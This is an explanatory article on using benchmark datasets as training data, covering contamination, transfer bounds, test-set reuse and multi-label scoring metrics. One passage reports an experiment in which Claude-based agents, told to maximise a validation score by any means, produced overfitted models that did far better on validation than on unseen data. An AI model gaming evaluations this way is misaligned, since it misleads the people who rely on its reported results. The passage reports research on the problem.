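# Using benchmark datasets as training data: transfer, label formats and later test scores

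## How a dataset built for testing comes to be used for training

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks might be exam questions, photographs to sort or short programs to write. The rule turns a model's answers into a number, most often the percentage it gets right. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adopts a fuller definition, in which a benchmark combines one or more test datasets with a performance metric, represents some task or ability, and gives a research community a shared framework for comparison. Under this definition, a test dataset is "distinct from the training data". Developers use benchmark data in many ways that make this separation harder to maintain, and some of those uses are legitimate.

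### Splits, and benchmarks without a training split

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its outputs fit a set of examples more closely. A model can fit examples by memorising them, so a good score on those examples is little evidence that it will do well on new ones. Dataset makers therefore divide their data into parts called splits. Developers fit the model on the training split, then use the validation split to choose between versions of the model and to pick settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. They save the test split for the final score. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025), a scheme for describing benchmarks in the sciences, calls for one standard division with no overlap between the parts. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*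 summarises the convention as "Anything goes on the training set", with the test set used to rank the models. Under statistical theory, test sets should be locked away, but machine-learning researchers publish them online, where the popular ones are downloaded millions of times.

*SAGE-QA* (2026) is an ordinary case of training and testing on the same dataset, SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset in which some questions have no answer in the accompanying passage. The paper trains models on 87,000 examples from the official training split and scores them on 10,000 from the public validation split, about half of them unanswerable. The validation split serves as the test set, and no example appears in both sets.

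Many newer benchmarks have no training set comparable to those 87,000 examples. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) explains why its benchmark, MMLU, doesn't include a large one. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Large language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training on huge quantities of text, so a test of that knowledge needs no training questions. Practice questions are also a poor way to teach a field. Fewer than 5,000 multistate bar exam questions were available, while one legal encyclopedia runs to 164 volumes. After the team trained a small model, RoBERTa-base, on about 2,000 extra law questions, it scored 32.8% on the professional law test, where guessing earns 25%. Finally, a model trained and tested on the same kind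 of questions can exploit accidental patterns in them, such as a tendency for the longest option to be right. A model trained only on books has had less chance to learn such patterns.

MMLU supplies five development questions per subject, 1,540 validation questions and 14,079 test questions. The development questions are for few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few worked examples in the model's prompt without changing the model's parameters.

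Some benchmarks have no training split because their makers don't want anyone to train on the data. *TLA+-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for turning plain English into formal software specifications, asks users to keep it out of training data but acknowledges that its permissive licence cannot enforce the request.

### The vocabulary of reuse

Suppose a hotel chain wants a model to classify its guests' reviews as positive or negative but has very few labelled reviews. It takes a general language model and trains it further on a public benchmark of film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset is called *fine-tuning*. The film reviews are the *source dataset*, which the model trains on, and the hotel reviews are the *target dataset*, which it is meant to perform well on. *Transfer* is the change in performance on the hotel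 reviews that results from training on the film reviews, and it can be negative.

Film reviews and hotel reviews differ in topic and wording. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for a thriller but a complaint about a shower. Such a difference between the inputs of two datasets is called *domain shift*, as is a change of language or camera. The *label space* is the set of labels that a dataset allows, here just "positive" and "negative". The hotel chain may want other labels for its reviews, such as "noise", "price", "staff" and "cleanliness". The film dataset is *single-label*, since each review has exactly one label. The hotel dataset would be *multi-label*, since a review that complains of both noise and price would get two labels and a review that mentions none of these topics would get none. Two datasets with the same label names have a *label-definition mismatch* if they define those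 labels differently, for example if one counts a three-star review as positive and the other counts it as negative.

Transfer between benchmarks can be substantial. UnifiedQA's developers had fine-tuned it on other question-answering datasets, and when Hendrycks and colleagues tested it on MMLU without further tuning, it scored 48.9%. GPT-3, which was more than ten times larger but had no such fine-tuning, scored 43.9%. The two models also differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough estimate of the fine-tuning's effect.

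### Forms of reuse, from the training split to the live test

Training on a benchmark's official training split is accepted practice, and a score on the separate test split remains valid afterwards. Many benchmarks include enough training data for this. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found 37 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples in a standard library of language-model tests. They fine-tuned 61 models on the training data of 24 of these before testing them, so that all the models had the same preparation. Where a benchmark had no validation split, they set aside a fifth of the training data for validation. Scores from models trained on the training split are not directly comparable with scores from models that were not, so a table that lists both needs to mark the difference.

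Developers also use a benchmark's training split to generate new training data. They give its items to a language model and ask for paraphrases or new problems of the same kind. They use no test items, and they describe the practice openly in their technical reports. However, it carries a greater risk of producing near-copies of test items than training on the split itself does of including them. If the benchmark's training and test items closely resemble one another, a model that produces a hundred variants of each training item may well produce a near-copy of a test item by accident.

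A dataset without a training split can still yield one if somebody divides it, and sometimes its makers do. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) is a plan for a 600-item translation test in Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama. It opens 420 items to any use, including fine-tuning, and submitters promise not to look at the other 180 while building their systems. The plan is to publish both parts, so the separation depends on that promise. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, relies less on trust. It keeps 500 test items unpublished and releases 498 for validation, none of which shares a question with a test item.

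When a user of the dataset splits it into a training part and a held-out part, the score on the held-out part can be valid, provided the two parts contain no near-duplicates. However, that score is not comparable with published scores on the full set. The full set is also no longer a fair test of that model, because it includes some of the model's training data.

A test set can also become training data once it has been replaced. NitiBench+ has a reserve of 672 items to replace the test split if it leaks. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical-physics calculations, generates its 1,200 test items from a program and a secret key, so a new key produces a new test. Once a replacement is in use, the old items are ordinary labelled data and training on them is legitimate. It is also excellent preparation for the new test, particularly when the same program generated both. However, all laboratories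 need to have stopped using the old items as a test. One laboratory may consider a test set finished while another still reports its main result on it, and a model trained on that set cannot be included in the old ranking.

Researchers agree that training a model on the items it will be tested on invalidates its score, whether or not the developer intended it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call such training the most notorious violation of the benchmarking protocol. The presence of test items, or close versions of them, in a model's training data is called *contamination*. It can happen when developers collect text in bulk from public web pages that contain test items, or when a test set is mislabelled. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*,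 found that their software had taken in a test set whose only split was labelled "train". To avoid contamination, the US standards agency NIST began a testing programme in July 2026 that withholds its test data from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### Contamination and training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues distinguish contamination from *training on the test task*, their term for training that draws on knowledge of a benchmark's task without containing its test items. For example, a developer might mix question-and-answer templates into pretraining. A subtler way is to try several mixtures of pretraining text and keep whichever gives the best benchmark results, which doesn't require any benchmark text in the training data. The researchers say that training on the test task "is not a malpractice"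 and regard it as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

Preparing models for a test still distorts comparisons between them. The Max Planck essay likens the problem to choosing between a better student who prepared little for an exam and a worse one who crammed. Newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU than older ones trained with equal computing power, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues attribute most of that lead to such preparation.

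Contamination and training on the test task call for different remedies. Contamination involves particular test items, so a developer can in principle search the training data for them and delete the matches, a procedure known as *decontamination*. A tester can also write new questions that no model has seen. Neither step removes the advantage of a model that has practised the *kind* of question, because that advantage carries over to new questions in the same format. A paraphrase of a test item is contamination, whereas a paraphrase of a training item is training on the test task, but an inspector may be unable to tell them apart in a corpus of synthetic text with no record of its sources.

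### Why developers want the data

A benchmark already comes with reliable answers, which are the hardest part of a dataset to produce. The MMLU questions came from sources such as practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing examination. Hendrycks and colleagues found that unspecialised online workers answered only 34.5% of the test correctly, and estimated that experts would score about 90%, so an ordinary labelling service could not have produced the answer key.

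A program can also check the answers. This matters more now than it did in 2020, because a standard stage of training has the model attempt problems and reinforces the attempts that a program marks correct. This stage uses large numbers of problems with known results, and mathematics and coding benchmarks consist almost entirely of such problems.

Benchmark items also have a fixed layout, with the question, options and answer in known places, so a short script can turn thousands of them into training text. For its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, NVIDIA used benchmark training items as seeds for new questions in order to capture "task structure, domain, difficulty, and answer format" (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026).

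Developers also want better scores, and some say so. *Olmo 3* (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) describes one of its synthetic datasets as "targeted to improve performance on the MATH benchmark", a set of competition mathematics problems.

### Benchmark-derived data in current recipes

The institute built that dataset, TinyMATH, by generating 100 new, similar problems for each of the 7,500 problems in the MATH training split, then writing solutions in Python code and two kinds of conversational text discussing them. The result is 1.14 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a little over 1% of Olmo 3's mid-training mix. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines mid-training as an intermediate stage in which a pretrained model trains on a smaller, higher-quality mixture to improve particular skills.

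The institute tested TinyMATH in a short trial, training the model on equal parts TinyMATH and web text. The model gained 13.2 points on MATH and 13.9 on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. In a similar trial, a larger block of synthetic mathematics raised GSM8K by 38.2 points and MATH by 10.4. This block came from the previous Olmo model and made up 10.7% of the mix. Its makers had used the GSM8K test set to measure its success. According to *Diffract* (2026), more than half of the block is a single synthetic dataset called TinyGSM-MIND. The gains in both trials are measured against the model's scores before the trial, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training itself.

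The institute also decontaminated the mix, using software that looks for runs of words shared with any split of any benchmark in its test suite. This includes training splits, because for some benchmarks the institute scores its models on the training split to get a larger sample. This kind of filter catches copies, but a newly written problem modelled on a MATH training item will usually pass because it shares few long runs of words with the original. TinyMATH would be of no use if the filter removed such problems. Another 5% of the mix comes from Flan, a collection of existing language datasets recast as instructions. The developers had removed the training, validation and test items of the benchmarks they evaluate on from this collection.

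NVIDIA generated questions from the training splits of "many public datasets" covering science, commonsense reasoning, mathematics, code and reading comprehension, and says it left out the test splits. In a trial with 100 billion tokens of continued pretraining, the new data raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, from 64.8 to 66.6 and left mathematics scores almost unchanged. The score on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9. GPQA has no training split, so if NVIDIA excluded test splits throughout, the 11-point gain is transfer from other datasets' questions.

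The same company also converted existing legal datasets into test-like form. It recast CaseHOLD, a dataset of court holdings, as multiple-choice questions, and turned clauses from an annotated collection of contracts into questions about each clause's type. With these and other legal texts added to its training data, a smaller Nemotron model's average on the LegalBench tasks rose from 64.6 to 74.7. The trial added all the legal material together, including raw regulations and case summaries, so it cannot show how much the recast datasets contributed.

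Droste and colleagues, who built the publicly funded German–English model Soofi S, cite both companies' recipes as precedent for including QA-base, a dataset of paraphrased training splits from 25 standard benchmarks in English and German. They liken it to TinyMATH, Olmo's Flan subset and NVIDIA's seeded questions. The comparison with Flan is loose, because the items of the tested benchmarks had been removed from Flan. QA-base makes up only about 0.05% of the pool for the model's second training phase, but that is still 3.3 billion tokens.

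Developers can also train on benchmark-style data that others have made. NVIDIA publishes a synthetic training collection that includes what *EngGPT2* (2026) describes as "MMLU-style general QA", and the developers of both EngGPT2 and Soofi S trained on it. Training on such a collection partly prepares a model for MMLU's format, whether or not its developers intended that.

All of these recipes are public, which is unusual. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 language models and found that the developers of only 9 had published enough for outsiders to judge how much the training and test data overlapped.

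## What theory predicts about transfer and about reused test sets

The hotel chain that trains a model on film reviews would like to know beforehand how many hotel reviews the model will get wrong. Learning theory gives an upper limit on that number, though not the number itself, and the terms of the limit show which differences between two datasets matter. Related theory gives a limit on how far test scores can differ from a model's true performance when developers reuse the same test set many times.

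### The bound on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the following for models that choose between two labels:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

Each error is a rate over all items of a kind, including items nobody has collected. The source error is therefore the share of all film reviews that the model misclassifies.

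The divergence measures how much the inputs of the two datasets differ, counting only differences that can affect the type of model in use. Two models of that type may disagree with each other more often on film reviews than on hotel reviews, or the reverse. The divergence is twice the largest gap between the two disagreement rates that any pair of such models can produce. Estimating it takes no labels, because the models are compared only with each other. A rough method is to train a classifier to tell film reviews from hotel reviews. The better the classifier does, the greater the divergence. Ben-David and colleagues rejected a more obvious measure, the total difference between the two distributions of inputs, because nobody can estimate it accurately from a finite sample and because it includes differences that can't affect any model of the given type.

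λ concerns the labels. Of all models of the given type, one has the lowest combined error on the two datasets, and λ is that model's error rate on film reviews plus its error rate on hotel reviews. If λ is near zero, a single model could do both jobs.

The proof compares the trained model with the joint model, which is the model with the lowest combined error on the two datasets. When the trained model misclassifies a hotel review, either the joint model misclassifies it too or the two models disagree. The trained model's target error is therefore at most the joint model's target error plus the rate of disagreement on hotel reviews. That rate exceeds the rate of disagreement on film reviews by at most half the divergence. The models disagree on a film review only when one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Together, these bounds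 show that the trained model's target error is at most its source error plus half the divergence plus λ, the sum of the joint model's errors on both datasets.

### What a larger source dataset can change

A developer can measure the source error only on a finite sample, so the bound needs a sampling term to cover the difference between the measured error and the true one. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives this term as a constant times √(d/n), where n is the number of labelled source examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of model is. Four times as much source data of the same kind halves this term but does not change the divergence or λ.

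Suppose two datasets contain the same reviews, but their makers labelled 15% of them differently because they disagree about what counts as positive. Any model's answer for a review they labelled differently is wrong in one dataset or the other, so its two error rates add up to at least 15%. λ is therefore at least 0.15, even though the divergence is zero because the inputs are identical. A model that reproduces the source labels perfectly gets exactly 15% of the target labels wrong.

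The table below shows the effect of more data in this example. The calculation uses a λ of exactly 0.15, a training error of zero, and a d of 1,601, the value for the simple word-counting classifier that Ben-David and colleagues used. It also uses a constant of 1, as they did in their approximation.

| Labelled source examples | Sampling term | λ | Upper limit on target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.316 | 0.15 | 47% |
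| 160,000 | 0.100 | 0.15 | 25% |
| 1.6 million | 0.032 | 0.15 | 18% |
| 16 million | 0.010 | 0.15 | 16% |

By definition, no model's source and target errors add up to less than λ, so the target error is at least λ minus the source error. A model that misclassifies 2% of the source items in this example must misclassify at least 13% of the target items, and fitting the source labels better only raises that minimum. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) concludes that when the joint error is too large, a source-trained classifier "can never be approximately correct" on the target. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that reducing the divergence between the two datasets' inputs can also be insufficient when no model has a low error on both datasets.

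### Shifts in inputs, label frequencies and label definitions

Film and hotel reviews differ mainly by domain shift, which enters the bound through the divergence. A developer can partly correct for it without target labels by giving more weight in training to source examples that resemble target items. Mohri, in *Advanced Machine Learning*, lists two conditions for one such correction: the labelling rule is the same in both datasets, and the inputs of one fall within the range of the other. Weighting cannot make up for kinds of input that the source dataset lacks, such as comments about a shower if no film review mentions one. In some cases, weighting raises the error considerably.

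Datasets can also differ in how common each label is. Suppose half the film reviews are positive but only a fifth of the hotel reviews are. The hotel chain can estimate this share without labelling any hotel reviews, provided that positive reviews look alike in both datasets and negative ones do too. It first tests the model on spare film reviews, where the model labels 90% of positive reviews and 20% of negative reviews as positive. It then runs the model on unlabelled hotel reviews, and the model labels 34% as positive. If p is the true share of positive hotel reviews, then 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.34, so p = 0.2. The chain can now retrain with more weight on negative examples, or require stronger evidence before the model answers "positive". If uncorrected, a shift in label frequencies adds to the divergence because it changes the mix of inputs, and it also changes the best guess for ambiguous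 reviews.

By contrast, no method can correct a shift in label definitions using only unlabelled target items. Suppose two hotel datasets contain identical reviews, but one is labelled by the film dataset's rule and the other by a rule that gives 15% of the reviews a different label. A developer who has only the film data and the unlabelled hotel reviews has the same information in both cases and so trains the same model. That model's error rates on the two hotel datasets add up to at least 15%, so it gets at least 7.5% of the reviews wrong on one of them. For the same reason, nobody can estimate λ without target labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that a developer with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source model.

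The corrections for inputs and for label frequencies rest on assumptions that unlabelled data cannot confirm. When a model labels fewer hotel reviews than film reviews as positive, the guests may be less happy, or they may express their happiness in words that film critics don't use. A few hundred target labels would usually show which explanation is right. Written labelling instructions can also show that two datasets define their labels differently. Ben-David and colleagues counted Amazon reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive. They discarded the three-star reviews, which two datasets would be most likely to label differently.

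A developer who has some labelled target examples can train on both datasets and choose how much weight each gets. Ben-David and colleagues worked out the weights that minimise their bound. Above a threshold of d/A² target examples, the best weight for the source data is zero, even if the supply of source data is infinite. Below it, source data helps if there is enough of it. A is the total discrepancy between the datasets, which is the sum of half the divergence, λ and the uncertainty in estimating the divergence. Ben-David and colleagues set d to 1,601 and A to 0.715 to resemble their review data, which gives a threshold of about 3,130 target examples. A further 15% of conflicting labels would raise A to 0.865 and lower the threshold to about 2,140.

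### How loose the transfer bound is

The formula ranks options better than it predicts errors. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers on reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware and tested them on reviews of clothing. Sources estimated to be further from clothing gave higher errors, and the weights that minimised the bound also gave low errors in practice. However, the bound's values were of no use as predictions of error. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above 0.5, so the upper limit on error was higher than the error rate of a coin toss.

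These bounds are even looser for neural networks, because d grows with the number of parameters. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, calculated existing bounds of this kind for image classifiers and found that all of them were vacuous, meaning that they ruled out nothing of interest. Much of the looseness came from the sampling terms, especially where these interacted with the measure of shift. The guarantees improved greatly when they combined each bound with a newer analysis that takes the particular training data into account. The limits in the table above are therefore far too pessimistic as forecasts, but the 15% floor in that example is exact, because it follows from counting the conflicting labels.

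### Test items in the training data

No source dataset transfers better to a benchmark's test items than the other items in the same test set. All the items share the same makers, style and labelling rule, so the divergence is about zero and λ is as low as it can be. This complicates the usual calculations about contamination.

Suppose a test has N items and the model saw a share c of them in training. It answers a share m of the seen items correctly and a share a of the held-out items, meaning those of which it saw no version. It then gets cN × m seen items and (1 − c)N × a held-out items right. Dividing the total by N gives

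observed score = (1 − c)a + cm

If a is 60%, m is 90% and c is 20%, the observed score is 48 + 18 = 66%. This score equals a + c(m − a), so the inflation is c(m − a), here 6 points. That would put the model ahead of an uncontaminated competitor that scores 64%. If only 1% of the items had leaked, the inflation would be 0.3 points.

This calculation assumes that the seen items are as hard as the others, but items that circulate widely online may well be easier. If the model would have answered 80% of the seen items correctly without training on them, its clean score would have been 48 + 16 = 64%. Contamination would then have added 2 points instead of 6, with a, m and c unchanged. The gap between seen and held-out items therefore doesn't by itself show how much contamination raised the score.

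The formula also treats a as fixed, but researchers have found in controlled experiments that practice on the seen items can improve the model's accuracy on the unseen ones. Suppose it raises accuracy on unseen items from 60% to 65%. The observed score is then 52 + 18 = 70%. An inspector who deletes the seen items and rescores the model gets 65% and concludes that contamination added 5 points, when it added 10. To find the original 60%, the inspector would need a copy of the model trained without the test items. The 5 points the inspector misses may be real skill at this kind of question, in which case they distort comparisons in the same way as training on the test task.

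### Choosing models by their test score

Developers can also inflate a test score without training on any test item. If a team trains 1,000 versions of a model, scores each on the test set and publishes the best, part of that version's lead is probably due to luck. Decontamination cannot fix this, because the developer gets information about the test set through the scores, and the training data contain no test items to remove.

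Repeated scoring leaks much less information about a test set's answers than training on them does. The answer key to MMLU's 14,079 four-option test items contains at most 28,158 bits. The developer learns from each score only how many answers were right, which is less than 14 bits. Even with the best possible strategy, reconstructing a key with the full 28,158 bits would take more than 2,000 scores, whereas training on the test file exposes a model to every answer in a single pass.

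How much reusing a test set can distort its scores depends on whether developers use earlier scores to design later models. If a team chooses all its models before seeing any scores, Hoeffding's inequality limits the likely error. With 10,000 test items, a single model's score is within 1.4 percentage points of its true accuracy with at least 95% probability. To cover every score at once with the same probability, the margin must widen to 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million. It grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models.

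The guarantee no longer holds when earlier scores influence later models. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples (a holdout is a test set that the developer keeps aside). Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. As many analysts do, they picked out attributes that correlated with the label in the training set and kept those whose correlation had the same sign in the holdout set. They then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, which scored over 63% on both sets but about 50% on fresh data. The holdout score was too high because the researchers had also used the holdout set to choose the attributes.

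In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) used the effect to design an attack on competition leaderboards. The attacker submits k random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and submits the majority vote of the lists kept. These lists agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their slight advantages. The attacker learns nothing about the task, but the final score exceeds the true accuracy by an amount proportional to √(k/n), where n is the number of test items.

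"True accuracy" in this theory means accuracy on new items drawn from the same distribution as the test items. If a developer picks a pretraining mixture by its MMLU score, that score may therefore be valid by this standard, provided the model would do equally well on new MMLU questions. The theory has no bearing on whether the model is also more accurate on other kinds of questions about law or medicine.

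### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Collecting a new test set for every question that depends on earlier answers is safe, but the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of questions. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, makes this observation and proposes an alternative, the reusable holdout, which keeps the test set behind a program called Thresholdout. The developer has the training set and may ask the program about any model. The program compares the model's accuracy on the training set and the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training accuracy, so the developer learns only that the model does not overfit. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout accuracy plus random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. The program stops answering when the budget runs out. The noise comes from differential privacy, a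 technique for publishing statistics that reveal almost nothing about any one record. The number of questions the program can answer safely grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them involve overfitting. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false accuracy of 63%.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards, where entrants care only about their best result. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds that score to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of 5 points, a score can improve only about 20 times, however many models the entrant submits, so there are only a limited number of score sequences the entrant could see and respond to. With k submissions and n test examples, the worst-case error is proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3),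 while on an ordinary leaderboard the error can grow with √k. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added randomness to the rule and improved the dependence on test size from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). Entrants can weaken the protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

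Both methods work only if the developer cannot see the test labels. They do not protect a benchmark whose answers are online, since anyone can download it and compute exact scores locally.

### Why repeated use does less harm than the worst case

The guarantees are as loose as those for transfer. Suppose a developer puts 1,000 questions to Thresholdout, fewer than 10 of which involve overfitting, and wants a 95% probability that every answer is within 5 points of the truth. The theorem's formula then requires about 69 million holdout items. Dwork and colleagues used 10,000 in their experiment, with settings below those the proof requires. For the Ladder, with 10,000 test items and 1,000 submissions, the published theorem guarantees an error of at most about 16 points, which is too loose to rank models that differ by one or two points.

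Real competitions show far smaller errors, even without these protections. Blum and Hardt recomputed the rankings of a photo-quality contest on the competition site Kaggle, which had 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. The ordinary leaderboard had overfitted very little, and the Ladder produced nearly the same order. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined over a hundred Kaggle competitions, comparing the public rankings with the final ones, which Kaggle bases on separate test data that it uses only once. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting, consistent with what researchers found when they rebuilt the ImageNet test set.

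Several explanations fit these results. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are already, in effect, following the Ladder's rule. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst-case inflation falls roughly with the square root of the number of classes, as long as submissions are few relative to test items. A benchmark with 1,000 image categories is therefore much harder to exploit than one with yes-or-no answers.

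Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested another explanation: successful methods can be described in a few words, and there are too few such descriptions for one of them to fit a test set's quirks by chance. They had AI agents based on Claude develop models for eight datasets, using scores on a validation set. A second agent then had to reproduce each result from the training data and a very short description. Descriptions of 32 tokens were usually enough, and 16 were enough for one language-model recipe. In another experiment, agents that were told only whether each attempt had beaten their previous best did as well as agents that saw full scores. This version of the Ladder also gives usable guarantees. With 5,000 validation items, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the margin of error is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the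 last.

The reassurance applies only to developers who aren't trying to exploit the test. When Bertran and colleagues gave the agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 recorded models did over 10% better on the validation set than on data the agents had never seen. A second agent working from a short description could not reproduce those gains.

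## How single-label and multi-label formats change scores

The bounds and formulas above count every answer as right or wrong. That suits a film review labelled positive or negative. But a guest can complain about both noise and price in one hotel review, and a model that labels only the noise complaint is partly right. Researchers can score such an answer in several ways, and the same model can get 60% by one and 100% by another.

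### Five scores for the same answers

Suppose the hotel chain has 100 reviews and ten topic labels. Sixty reviews have one true label, 30 have two and 10 have three, which makes 150 true labels. A single-label model gives each review one label, and that label is always correct.

The *top-1 hit rate* is the share of items for which the model's highest-scoring label is one of the true labels. This model scores 100%. *Exact-match accuracy* is the share of items for which the model gives all the true labels and no others. Here the model scores 60%, because its answer is incomplete for the 40 reviews with more than one topic.

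*Hamming loss* is the share of item-label pairs that the model gets wrong, where each pair is a yes-or-no question about whether the label applies to the item. Here the model misses 50 labels across 1,000 pairs, so its loss is 5%. This figure looks good partly because most of the right answers are "no". A model that never assigned any label would have a loss of only 15%.

The F1 score combines *precision*, the share of the model's labels that are correct, with *recall*, the share of the true labels that the model gives. It equals twice the number of correct labels, divided by the number of labels the model gives plus the number of true labels. *Micro-averaged* F1 applies this formula to all the labels pooled together. The hotel model gives 100 labels, all correct, so its micro-F1 is 200/(100 + 150) = 0.80. *Macro-averaged* F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual labels, so a rare label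 counts as much as a common one.

The model's macro-F1 depends on which labels it leaves out. Suppose five topics are common, with 20 mentions each, and five are rare, with 10 each. Every review mentions one common topic, and rare topics appear only alongside a common one. If the model always predicts only the common topic, its F1 is 1 for five labels and 0 for the other five, so its macro-F1 is 0.50. If it instead misses five mentions of each topic, its macro-F1 is 0.76. The other four scores are the same in both cases.

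In the reverse case, the annotators recorded only one topic per review, and a better model gives all 150 true labels. The scorer counts 50 of them as errors, so the model's precision is 67%. Its micro-F1 (0.80), exact match (60%) and Hamming loss (5%) are the same as those of the one-label model scored against complete annotations, even though the one-label model misses a third of the topics.

Recording only one topic per review lowers even the hit rate. If the annotators picked the recorded topic at random, a model that ranks a true topic first matches their choice on all the one-topic reviews, half of the two-topic reviews and a third of the three-topic reviews, or 78% on average. A model can do reliably better only if the annotators had a habit, such as recording the first complaint, and the model has learned it.

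Real datasets can have more correct labels per item than this one. The test set of *imSitu*, a collection of photographs labelled with the event they show, had one label for each of its 25,200 images. For *The Demon is in Ambiguity* (2025), eight annotators marked every event they could see, which raised the total to about 119,000 labels, or 4.74 per image. A model that gives one correct label per photograph would have a hit rate of 100% on the new annotations but a micro-F1 of 0.35.

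### Thresholds and label frequency

A single-label model picks the label with the highest probability. A multi-label model usually calculates a separate probability for each label and outputs every label whose probability is above a threshold, often 0.5. The threshold doesn't affect the hit rate, but it affects all the other scores, and the best threshold for one score may not be the best for another.

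Suppose the hotel chain lowers its threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. The model now gives the 50 labels it had missed, but it also adds one false label to each of the 60 one-topic reviews. Its micro-F1 improves from 0.80 to 0.83, but its Hamming loss worsens from 5% to 6% and its exact match falls from 60% to 40%.

Predicting one more label, with probability p of being true, adds 2p on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 whenever p is more than half the current F1, here 0.40, but it reduces Hamming loss only when p is above 0.5. Of the 110 labels that the lower threshold adds, 45% are true, so adding them improves F1 but worsens Hamming loss. Two laboratories with identical models could therefore publish different answers if they tuned the threshold for different measures.

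The format of the training labels also shifts the best threshold. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2021) considers an image that has two correct labels and appears in training equally often with each. The model minimises its training loss by giving each label a probability of one half. By the same reasoning, three labels would get a third each. If a hotel model trained on such data required a probability above 0.5, it might identify every topic and still give no labels to the 40 reviews with several topics. A threshold of 0.3 would recover all 150 labels.

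F1 also depends on how common a label is. Suppose a model correctly flags 90% of the reviews that mention noise and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 20% of the reviews in a dataset mention noise, the model's F1 for that label is 0.86. If only 2% do, its F1 is 0.41, even though its error rates are the same. Single-label annotation changes how common each label is. In the example with common and rare topics, if annotators keep one topic at random, about 78 of the 100 common labels remain but only 22 of the 50 rare ones.

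Researchers who work with images often use *mean average precision* (mAP) to avoid choosing a threshold. For each label, they rank all the images from highest to lowest by the model's score for that label. At each image that has the label, they calculate the share of images with the label from the top of the ranking down to that image. They average these shares to get the label's average precision, and the mAP is the mean of the average precisions over all labels.

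mAP can change a lot while the hit rate barely changes. In *Spatial Consistency Loss for Training Multi-Label Classifiers from Single-Label Annotations*, Verelst, Rubenstein and colleagues (2022) further trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the single-label data it was originally trained on, but with a separate yes-or-no output for each label. On a multi-label test set, its hit rate went from 83.0% to 83.1%, while its mAP rose from 66.3 to 81.4. This is probably because the original training only trained the model to compare labels within one image, whereas mAP is calculated by comparing scores for one label across many images.

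### Ways of joining label lists

A developer who trains on several benchmarks has to decide how their labels correspond. The simplest method is to reduce each list of labels to yes or no, for example "mentions a topic" or "mentions none". This works for almost any pair of datasets but discards most of what the annotators recorded. All 100 reviews in the example would become "yes", so a model could name the wrong topic every time and still score 100%.

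Mapping both label lists to a coarser shared list keeps more of the data. *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (Bevandić, Oršić and colleagues, 2022) uses street scenes in which every pixel has a label. The Cityscapes dataset has one class for roads, while Vistas has eight, including potholes, manholes and crosswalks. Software can convert the Vistas labels automatically, but the model then doesn't learn to recognise potholes. Merging classes that overlap loses more detail. A pickup counts as a truck in VIPER, a car in Vistas and a van in ADE20k, so to reconcile the three without relabelling any images, a shared list would have to merge cars, vans and trucks into one class.

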